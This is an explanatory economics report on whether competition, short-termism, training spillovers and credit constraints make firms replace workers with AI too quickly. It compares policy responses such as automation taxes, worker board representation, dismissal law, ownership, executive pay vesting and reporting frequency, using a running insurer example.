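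The result also depends on how much of their lost pay workers recover. If they recovered 80% instead of 30%, the gap would be 8 points. If AI moved them into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because competitors would receive most of the extra spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely for now, since people who lost their jobs in the past often had large, lasting falls in earnings.

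In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, each of the five firms would still automate 58%. But owners may also invest their profits. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when savings from machines and AI could pay for further automation without any savings from workers. In its model, automation can keep financing itself even while workers' total income shrinks. That would not help a firm that sells to households, but it means falling wages need not stop automation.

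A more basic objection is that counting only profits and wages leaves out the benefit of lower prices. Firms in the model always produce and sell the same quantity, so when customers spend less, the price falls, and people who keep their incomes get the same products for less money. The level that maximises firms' joint profit is therefore not necessarily best for society. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar omission in a version where AI raises output.

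Nobody has measured the size of the effect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose their numbers for illustration, and say their paper's contribution is "identifying a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis". In the simulations in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation lowers long-run consumption when it mainly hurts low-skilled workers' incomes, and raises it when productivity gains dominate. Some externalities can also make firms automate too slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models how using AI generates data that make later automation easier. In its simulations, a planner who took this into account would automate faster than the market when AI cannot easily substitute one kind of task for another.

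### Which remedies work in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies. The table applies their formulas to the five firms.

| Remedy | Share each firm automates | Share that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises recovered pay to 60% | 66% | 50% |
| Giving workers all the profits | 58% | 35% |
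| Agreement among four of the five firms | 42% (the fifth automates 63%) | 35% |
| Tax of $28,000 per automated job | 35% | 35% |

A basic income gives customers the same extra amount to spend however many people a firm dismisses. A tax on profits takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. Retraining narrows the gap mainly by making more automation worthwhile.

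Only the tax on automation closes the gap, because it charges each firm for the sales that the other four lose when it lays off workers. A government would have to measure automation, and firms might move the work abroad. The right tax also depends on figures that nobody knows well. If displaced workers recovered all their pay, the right tax would be zero, and a $28,000 tax would stop firms from automating tasks they should automate.

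### Competitors hire the people a firm trains

A firm that trains a junior employee may lose her to a competitor that paid nothing for it. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that firms therefore train too little. In 1964 Gary Becker replied that, in a competitive labour market, workers' pay rises by the full value of any skill they can take elsewhere. This gives them good reason to pay for their own training by accepting low wages while they learn, and the market provides the right amount of training unless they can't afford to live on those wages.

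But firms often pay for such training themselves, as Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) point out in *Beyond Becker*. By a cautious estimate, large German firms in 1991 spent about DM 7,500 a year more on each apprentice than the apprentice's work was worth, although other firms could use the same skills. This can make sense if training raises a worker's output more than her pay, perhaps because changing jobs is difficult or other employers can't judge how good she is. Her employer then keeps part of the benefit. Her next employer also benefits, but neither she nor the firm that trained her takes that gain into account.

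Suppose training raises a claims reviewer's output by $20,000 a year and her pay by $12,000 a year for ten years. She spends the first four years with the insurer that trained her and the next six with a competitor. Ignoring discounting, she gains $120,000, the first insurer $32,000 and the competitor $48,000. If the training costs $160,000, she and the first insurer would lose money by funding it, because they gain only $152,000 between them, even though the total benefit is $200,000. If she has no savings to contribute, the insurer won't pay for any training that costs more than $32,000.

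AI can make this problem worse. Once it does the routine work that juniors used to learn from, even a far-sighted insurer may plan to hire experienced reviewers from competitors instead of training its own. If all insurers do this, there will eventually be too few experienced reviewers to hire. Ide's model of learning from experts leads to a similar loss.

Recent hiring fits this explanation. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that firms adopting AI coding tools hired fewer beginners for programming-related jobs but as many experienced people as before. In a survey reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 31.3% of firms expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, while 5.5% expected an increase. A firm can make such cuts without sacrificing its own long-run profit if many of the juniors it would have trained would have become experts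 at competing firms, although Rohde treats the cuts as short-termism.

Better loans for trainees would not solve this problem, according to Acemoglu and Pischke, because the next employer would still benefit without paying. They suggest subsidies or regulation, but warn that a subsidy achieves nothing if nobody can check whether the firm is training people. Moen and Rosen's model in *Does Poaching Distort Training?* has no distortion if firms and employees can coordinate, for example through long-term contracts. Without such coordination there is too little training, but subsidies still make matters worse.

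### Workers who cannot borrow

People who lose their jobs usually earn less at first and recover part of the loss as they find new work. They often can't borrow against their later pay. A dismissed reviewer may need $1,000 this month more than $1,500 in three years, while a firm with an 8% discount rate would prefer the $1,500.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows how this difference leads to too much automation. Displaced workers lose income immediately, when they need it most, but much of the output gain comes later, after they have moved to other jobs. Firms weigh these effects at the market interest rate, which does not reflect the needs of people who can't borrow. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi described such firms as "effectively too patient", the opposite of short-termism.

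Using a model fitted to US data, they estimate that under the best policy, automation would take 22 years to get halfway, rather than 16. A tax on automation would start at about 5% and rise to 7% over a decade. It would then fall to roughly zero by year 25, because workers need less protection once they have moved to other occupations. Workers in automated occupations would gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also calculate temporary taxes on the automation of routine jobs, but the purpose of those taxes is to limit automation's effects on inequality.

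The case for slowing AI may be weaker than the case for slowing earlier automation. Beraja and Zorzi note that language-processing AI tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily than the factory workers and cashiers whom earlier machines replaced.

### Keeping up with competitors

If AI produces more than the person it replaces, a firm can also use it to win customers from slower competitors. When every firm does this, none gains customers, but all have automated more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In their model, better AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much automation would maximise their joint profit.

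The same pressure could change the insurer's decision. In the original example, replacing the reviewers would cost a patient owner $2.0m. But suppose competitors' AI settles simple claims within an hour, and the insurer loses some customers by keeping its reviewers. If losing those customers reduces its profit by more than about $760,000 a year over the first three years, replacing the reviewers becomes the better choice. If the customers never return, a loss of about $290,000 a year over ten years is enough. If every insurer replaces its reviewers for this reason, none gains customers, and each is $2.0m worse off than if all had kept them.

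A patient insurer may also run out of cash, or become a takeover target, before its competitors' errors begin in year 4. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to push firms into giving up human oversight.

But patient firms can also benefit from competition. If the insurer loses $1m a year for three years and then gains $1m a year for seven, as customers leave competitors that make mistakes, keeping the reviewers is worth $3.5m more than replacing them. For this to happen, the insurer needs enough money to survive the first three years, and customers have to be able to recognise bad claims handling.

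### Telling short-termism from competition

Insurers in the same market face the same competitors and can buy similar software. If short-termism drives their decisions, however, insurers that are about to miss a profit forecast, or whose chief executives are about to sell shares, should replace more people with AI than the rest. The other explanations predict different patterns.

| Cause | Where firms should automate most or train least | Would more patient managers help? |
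|---|---|---|
| Short-termism | At firms under short-term pressure, compared with others in the same market | Yes |
| Sales lost by competitors | In industries with many competitors | No |
| Competitors hiring trained staff | Where employees can easily change firms | Only partly |
| Workers who cannot borrow | At firms of every kind, even monopolies | No, and it could make matters worse |

The number of competitors may be hard to use as a test. In the example, going from one firm to five raises automation by 28 points, but going from five to twenty adds only about 5. Industries with many small firms also differ from concentrated ones in their work, wages and access to capital. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, 43% of large firms in the information economy expected to cut entry-level hiring, well above the average for all firms. Competition, short-term pressure or having more work that AI can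 do could explain the difference.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. They suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. A convincing test would have to rule out a recession, which also causes layoffs and lower profits, and strong price competition, which can force firms to pass the whole saving on to customers.

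Short-termism can also spread through competition. If a listed insurer replaces its reviewers with AI to meet a forecast and uses the savings to cut its prices, a family-owned competitor may have to replace its reviewers too. Comparing the two insurers would then show no difference, which would wrongly suggest that short-termism played no part. To test for this effect, researchers could check whether patient firms cut more staff after a large share award vests at a listed competitor. Improvements in AI are unlikely to coincide with vesting dates, so they would be unlikely to explain such a pattern.

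Each remedy changes a different part of the decision. Making executives hold their shares for longer gives them more reason to care about losses in year 4, but it does not make them pay for a competitor's lost sales or a dismissed worker's debts. If short-sighted firms are forcing patient ones to automate, however, changing executives' pay at the listed insurers could also let the family-owned insurer keep its staff. A tax on automation would also restrain short-sighted firms, but it would penalise an insurer whose AI is better than its reviewers.

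## Do worker representation, employment law, ownership and reporting rules change the decision?

A tax on automation would raise the price of replacing people. Governments and shareholders can also change who takes part in the decision, how easily a company can dismiss staff, who owns it, and how it pays its managers and reports its results. Most research on these measures covers factories, robots and ordinary investment. The evidence on AI consists of a few legal cases, one bank's reversal and a European survey from before generative AI.

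### Employees on the board

Codetermination is the legal right of employees to take part in company decisions, through board seats or elected works councils. Germany has the best-known version. Its larger companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives, sets their pay and often has to approve large investments. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with 501 to 2,000 employees. They elect half at companies with more than 2,000, but the chair, who generally represents shareholders, can break a tie.

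A claims reviewer on the insurer's board could explain what the AI might miss, and would probably expect to still be working there in year 4. She would also have an interest in keeping her department open, even if the AI did the job better.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used a change in German law to study how worker directors affect companies. Until August 1994, nearly every German stock corporation, regardless of size, had to give employees a third of its supervisory board seats. The reform exempted new corporations with up to 500 employees, while existing ones had to keep their worker directors. Companies founded shortly before and after the change should otherwise be similar.

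In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with this kind of power would consume a company's capital and scare off investors. The German data contradict that prediction. Companies with worker directors paid about the same wages and had more fixed assets, such as buildings, equipment and patents. Estimates range from about 55% to 80% more fixed assets per employee, but they are very imprecise, and the highest is compatible with anything from a small increase to a tripling. Differences in employment and productivity could easily be due to chance.

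Jäger and colleagues suggest that worker representatives may look further ahead than shareholders or executives. Berthold Huber, a worker representative on the board of Siemens, said that shared governance "opposes short-term shareholder interests". But managers and staff may both enjoy working for a bigger company, at the owners' expense.

Most of the companies in the study were not listed and had no share price to protect, so the result can't show that worker directors offset pressure from the stock market. It also gives little reason to expect worker directors to resist AI, since more equipment per employee may mean that a company has automated more.

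### Works councils and new technology

Employees in all but the smallest German workplaces can also elect a works council, which deals with matters such as working hours, safety and layoffs. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which includes much ordinary software. Since 2021, employers have had to tell the council about planned uses of AI, and the council can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Belloc, Burdin and colleagues note in *Contested Transparency* that many countries give employee representatives some rights over digital monitoring.

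These rights protect workers from surveillance better than from replacement. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a works council block ChatGPT at a company where staff used it through private accounts. The employer could not see how they used it, so the rule on monitoring did not apply.

If the insurer were German, dismissing 100 reviewers would normally count as a major change to the business. The insurer would have to negotiate with its works council over whether and how to go ahead. If talks failed, an arbitration panel could order the insurer to compensate the staff. The council could delay the dismissals and make them more expensive, but could not forbid them.

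Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, found no sign that such rights lead employers to avoid new technology. In a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and other advanced technology. *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), an earlier version that covers 28 countries, found a similar link for AI software. Another version, *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2022), found that workplaces with representatives also trained staff more, and it found no evidence of job losses there.

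The survey compares workplaces at one moment, so it can't show that representation caused this pattern. Well-run workplaces may have both good technology and active representatives, and staff may elect representatives because they expect automation. Still, one would expect this pattern if representatives steered employers towards redesigning work around new tools, the kind of project short-term pressure discourages.

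The clearest example of employees changing a decision about AI is at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank then withdrew its 45 job cuts. Managers had missed or ignored what the staff knew, and the union could use the tribunal to make the bank respond. This worked because the problem appeared immediately. If the losses had started in year 4, the union would have had no rising call numbers to cite.

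### Making dismissal more expensive

Employment protection raises the cost of dismissing people through severance pay, notice periods or the risk of a lawsuit. Because the company pays this cost at the start, it affects even a manager who ignores later years. The table shows what replacing the reviewers is worth at different levels of severance. The last two columns count all ten years, one with the original later costs of $6m a year and the other with later costs of $3m a year, which would make the replacement a good idea.

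| Total severance | Manager who counts three years | Owner, later costs of $6m | Owner, later costs of $3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | +$6.3m | −$2.0m | +$10.4m |
| $8m | +$2.3m | −$6.0m | +$6.4m |
| $12m | −$1.7m | −$10.0m | +$2.4m |

The short-sighted manager rejects the project only if severance exceeds about $10.3m, or slightly more than a year's pay for each reviewer. At $12m the manager rejects both the good project and the bad one, because they look identical for the first three years. Severance therefore makes a short-sighted manager more cautious but no better at telling which projects are worthwhile. It may not deter a manager at all if the manager's target is adjusted profit, which commonly excludes severance.

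Employment protection can also give companies a reason to automate. In most US states, an employer can dismiss people for almost any reason, but some state courts have adopted a "good-faith exception", which lets employees sue over a dismissal made in bad faith, such as one meant to avoid paying a bonus they had earned. Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2022), in *Shielding firm value*, compared companies across states before and after courts adopted such exceptions. When dismissals became more expensive, companies developed more new production processes that cut costs, especially in industries where wages were a large part of costs.

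Process innovation grew by 6.1% to 13.4% more at companies in states that adopted the good-faith exception than at companies in other states, according to a summary from UBC Sauder. Companies did not react when only a neighbouring state adopted the exception, which makes a regional boom an unlikely explanation. The companies that were best at innovating bought more equipment and employed fewer people. Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2019), in an earlier version of *Shielding Firm Value*, report that these companies also became more productive and avoided a fall in value.

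European reforms that loosened employment protection had the opposite effect. In *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, Manera and Uccioli (2024) studied countries that sharply reduced protection for temporary workers between 2000 and 2016. Among innovative companies, the share introducing new products rose by 15%, while the share that specialised in improving processes fell by 35%. A company that can easily end a worker's contract has less reason to look for a machine to replace that worker.

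Neither study covers today's AI, which companies can rent instead of inventing. Renting probably makes automation an easier response to strict dismissal laws than it used to be, at least for office work. The effect of these laws also differs between companies. *Penalizing Underdogs* found that US employment protection led companies that had fallen behind their competitors to produce fewer and less influential patents, because they could not easily reorganise their staff.

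The case for employment protection is that workers have more reason to learn how their company works if they expect to stay, and the company has more reason to teach them. TUAC's *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026), a brief from the body representing trade unions at the OECD, argues that high turnover makes it harder to adopt technology that depends on experience and tacit knowledge. TUAC has an interest in this conclusion, but the European Commission accepted much of the argument in 2015. *Employment protection and investment opportunities* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that job security can encourage investment in such knowledge, while too much protection can harm productivity and innovation.

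Dismissal law also does not protect people a company never hires. Klarna, for example, shrank mostly by not replacing people who left. Stricter protection could keep the insurer's current reviewers in their jobs while giving the company another reason not to train new ones.

### Court rulings and laws on AI layoffs

Chinese courts and arbitrators have ruled on whether replacement by AI justifies a dismissal. In April 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published a case about a quality assurance supervisor surnamed Zhou, who earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* reports that Zhou checked the output of AI models until the company gave that work to AI as well. The company then offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month. When he refused, it ended his contract and offered about a year's pay in compensation.

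Under Chinese law, an employer may end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a relocation or merger, makes the contract impossible to carry out. The court held that replacing Zhou with AI was not such a change, and that a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. The ruling followed a Beijing arbitration case about a worker who collected map data. The arbitrators found that adopting AI was the company's own choice and that the company had shifted the risks of new technology onto its employee.

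That reasoning resembles the argument about externalities, since it makes the company bear a cost that would otherwise fall on the worker. Thubron explains in *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers* that companies can still use AI and reorganise, but they must negotiate, train workers and make reasonable offers of other jobs. Chinese courts also don't have to follow one another's decisions the way British or American courts often do. In August, Pak (2026) wrote in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that workers were still vulnerable because the country's leaders were pushing companies to adopt AI while the economy was weak.

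The rulings may indirectly help with oversight, because a company that has to offer its checkers comparable jobs keeps some of their knowledge, at least until they leave. But nobody has yet studied whether Chinese companies now replace fewer people or just avoid mentioning AI when they dismiss them.

American lawmakers have concentrated on disclosure. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers whether automation was a reason for large layoffs, as part of the notices they must file beforehand. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the federal Department of Labor. Such reports could improve on the current count of job cuts, which depends on employers' public announcements, but they would not make replacing workers with AI more expensive.

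Employers would still decide what counts as an AI layoff. A chief executive who wants to impress investors has a reason to credit AI, while one who fears a union or a new tax has a reason to blame weak demand. Companies that shrink by not filling vacancies might have nothing to report. The figures would be more useful if employers also had to state which tasks AI had taken over and, a year later, whether they had refilled the jobs.

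### Patient owners and entrenched managers

A family that plans to pass a company on to its children should care about losses in year 4. Family owners often know the business well, so they may also notice when it is losing expertise. In *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms* (2007), David Sraer and Thomas Thesmar found that French listed companies run by the founder's heirs kept employment steadier than other companies when sales in their industry rose or fell. These companies also paid lower wages, perhaps because employees accepted less money in return for more secure jobs.

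A family may keep people on out of loyalty or dislike of change rather than foresight. Families can also choose poor managers. In *Inside the Family Firm* (2007), Morten Bennedsen and colleagues studied Danish companies, where families were more likely to choose a relative as the next chief executive if the previous one's first child was a boy. Because a child's sex should not otherwise affect the business, they could use it to estimate the effect of choosing a relative. They found that choosing a relative lowered the company's yearly operating return on assets by at least four percentage points.

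Foundations own or control some large Danish companies, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A foundation has no heirs and usually can't sell the business easily, so it can wait decades for a return. In *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017), Christa Børsting and Steen Thomsen linked this form of ownership to better pay and longer employment. But foundation ownership doesn't rule out large layoffs. Novo Nordisk announced in September 2025 that it would cut about 9,000 jobs as competition in weight-loss drugs grew.

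Listed companies can have patient shareholders too. In a 1998 study of US companies whose profits were about to fall, Brian Bushee found that managers were generally less likely to cut research spending to prevent the fall if institutions such as pension funds owned more of the shares. But managers were more likely to cut it if most of the institutions traded frequently. In the vesting study, Edmans and his colleagues similarly found that the effect of vesting was generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders.

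Recent US policy may make it harder for such investors to influence managers. In October 2026, the SEC warned that investors who coordinate their pressure on companies can count as a group and no longer qualify for the simpler reporting rules for passive shareholders, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

Protecting companies from impatient shareholders also protects bad managers. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan examined US state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. After these laws passed, companies paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, while productivity and profitability fell. If managers had mainly been giving up valuable long-term projects for fear of a takeover, productivity should have risen.

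A complacent manager who wants a quiet life could cost the insurer's owners more than a short-sighted one. If the later costs are only $3m a year, the complacent manager gives up $10.4m by keeping the reviewers, about five times what the short-sighted manager loses in the original example.

These ownership studies cover jobs, pay, research spending and productivity, but none examined AI. Comparing family-owned insurers with listed ones would be a natural test, but patient owners might adopt AI slowly either because they foresee later problems or because they dislike change. A researcher would need to track the quality of claims handling for several years to tell which reason applies.

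### Paying managers later

Boards can give managers a longer horizon by making them wait before they sell their shares. Since 2018, Britain's corporate governance code has recommended that executives wait at least five years after a share award before selling the shares.

Suppose the insurer's chief executive can sell shares only at the end of year 5, after two bad years. If investors realise that five more will follow, the share price reflects the whole loss, and the chief executive faces the same −$2.0m as a long-term owner. But if investors think the trouble is over, the replacement still looks $3.5m better than keeping the reviewers. Longer vesting therefore works best if the losses start before the executive can sell and investors can recognise their cause.

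The best evidence that tying executives' pay to long-term results helps companies is still Flammer and Bansal's *Does a long-term orientation create value?* (2017). They compared companies where shareholder proposals for such pay narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. Because the outcome of such a close vote is nearly random, the two groups should be otherwise similar. Companies where the proposal passed became more valuable, performed better, and invested more in innovation and in relations with groups such as employees and customers.

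These proposals are usually advisory, so boards could ignore them. Companies with close votes also have many shareholders who already want a change, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Executives who can't sell their shares for years may demand higher pay, or avoid worthwhile risks because so much of their money depends on one company. The study predates generative AI and did not cover automation.

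Shareholders may soon lose this way of asking for longer-term pay. In September 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the rule that gives them a federal right to put proposals to a vote through a company's documents. A&O Shearman explains that this right would then depend on state law and each company's own rules. Another SEC proposal would exempt companies worth less than $2 billion from holding advisory votes on executives' pay. About 81% of the companies that report to the SEC are below that size.

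The SEC's November proposal on pay disclosure could make it easier for investors to see whether a layoff came shortly before a large executive share award vested. It would add a table showing the status of executives' share awards, which SEC (2026) describes as a way to track awards through their whole life. But the table would usually cover only the chief executive and finance chief, while companies now disclose the pay of five or more people, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026).

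### Reporting profits less often

If companies published profits less often, managers would have fewer targets to meet. The two main studies of this idea disagree.

US companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times between 1950 and 1970. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam compared companies that began reporting more often with similar ones that did not. Investment fell substantially at the companies that reported more often. After further tests, the researchers concluded that short-termism was the most likely reason.

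Britain required quarterly reports from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal compared companies that had to start reporting quarterly with those that already did so by choice. They found no significant effect on investment or research spending when the rule began. By the end of 2015, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped quarterly reporting. Those that stopped did not invest noticeably more, and they lost some analyst coverage.

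The British rule may have had little effect because a company could satisfy it with a written description of its business and no profit figure, so managers often had no new number to aim at. The American study covers reports that included profits, but from a period before most companies had analysts' forecasts to meet every quarter. Neither study measured training or the loss of experienced staff.

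In late November 2026, US companies still had to report quarterly, but the SEC had proposed on 5 May to let them report half-yearly instead. Each year, a company could tick a box to replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report containing the same kinds of information, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027. Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting* that the US audit regulator proposed a change on 3 November that could make it easier for companies that report half-yearly to raise capital.

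The SEC has argued that the change could reduce short-termism, while opponents worry that small investors would wait longer for news. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly claims that more than 200,000 people commented and that 99% opposed the proposal. Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026) reports only more than 5,000 comments, perhaps because the two counts treat identical campaign letters differently. A group of Wharton business school professors also thinks the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harm, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

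Many companies would probably keep publishing quarterly figures even if the SEC made semiannual reporting an option. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* explains that lenders often require quarterly figures and investors expect them. Larger companies that stopped could also face complaints from analysts, according to Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026).

Switching from quarterly to half-yearly reports might not change the insurer's decision. The insurer saves money for three years before the losses begin, so both kinds of report would show the saving equally clearly. The switch would help mainly if managers were dismissing reviewers to improve the results of a single bad quarter. It could also do harm, because investors would wait up to three months longer for the first figures showing that something had gone wrong.
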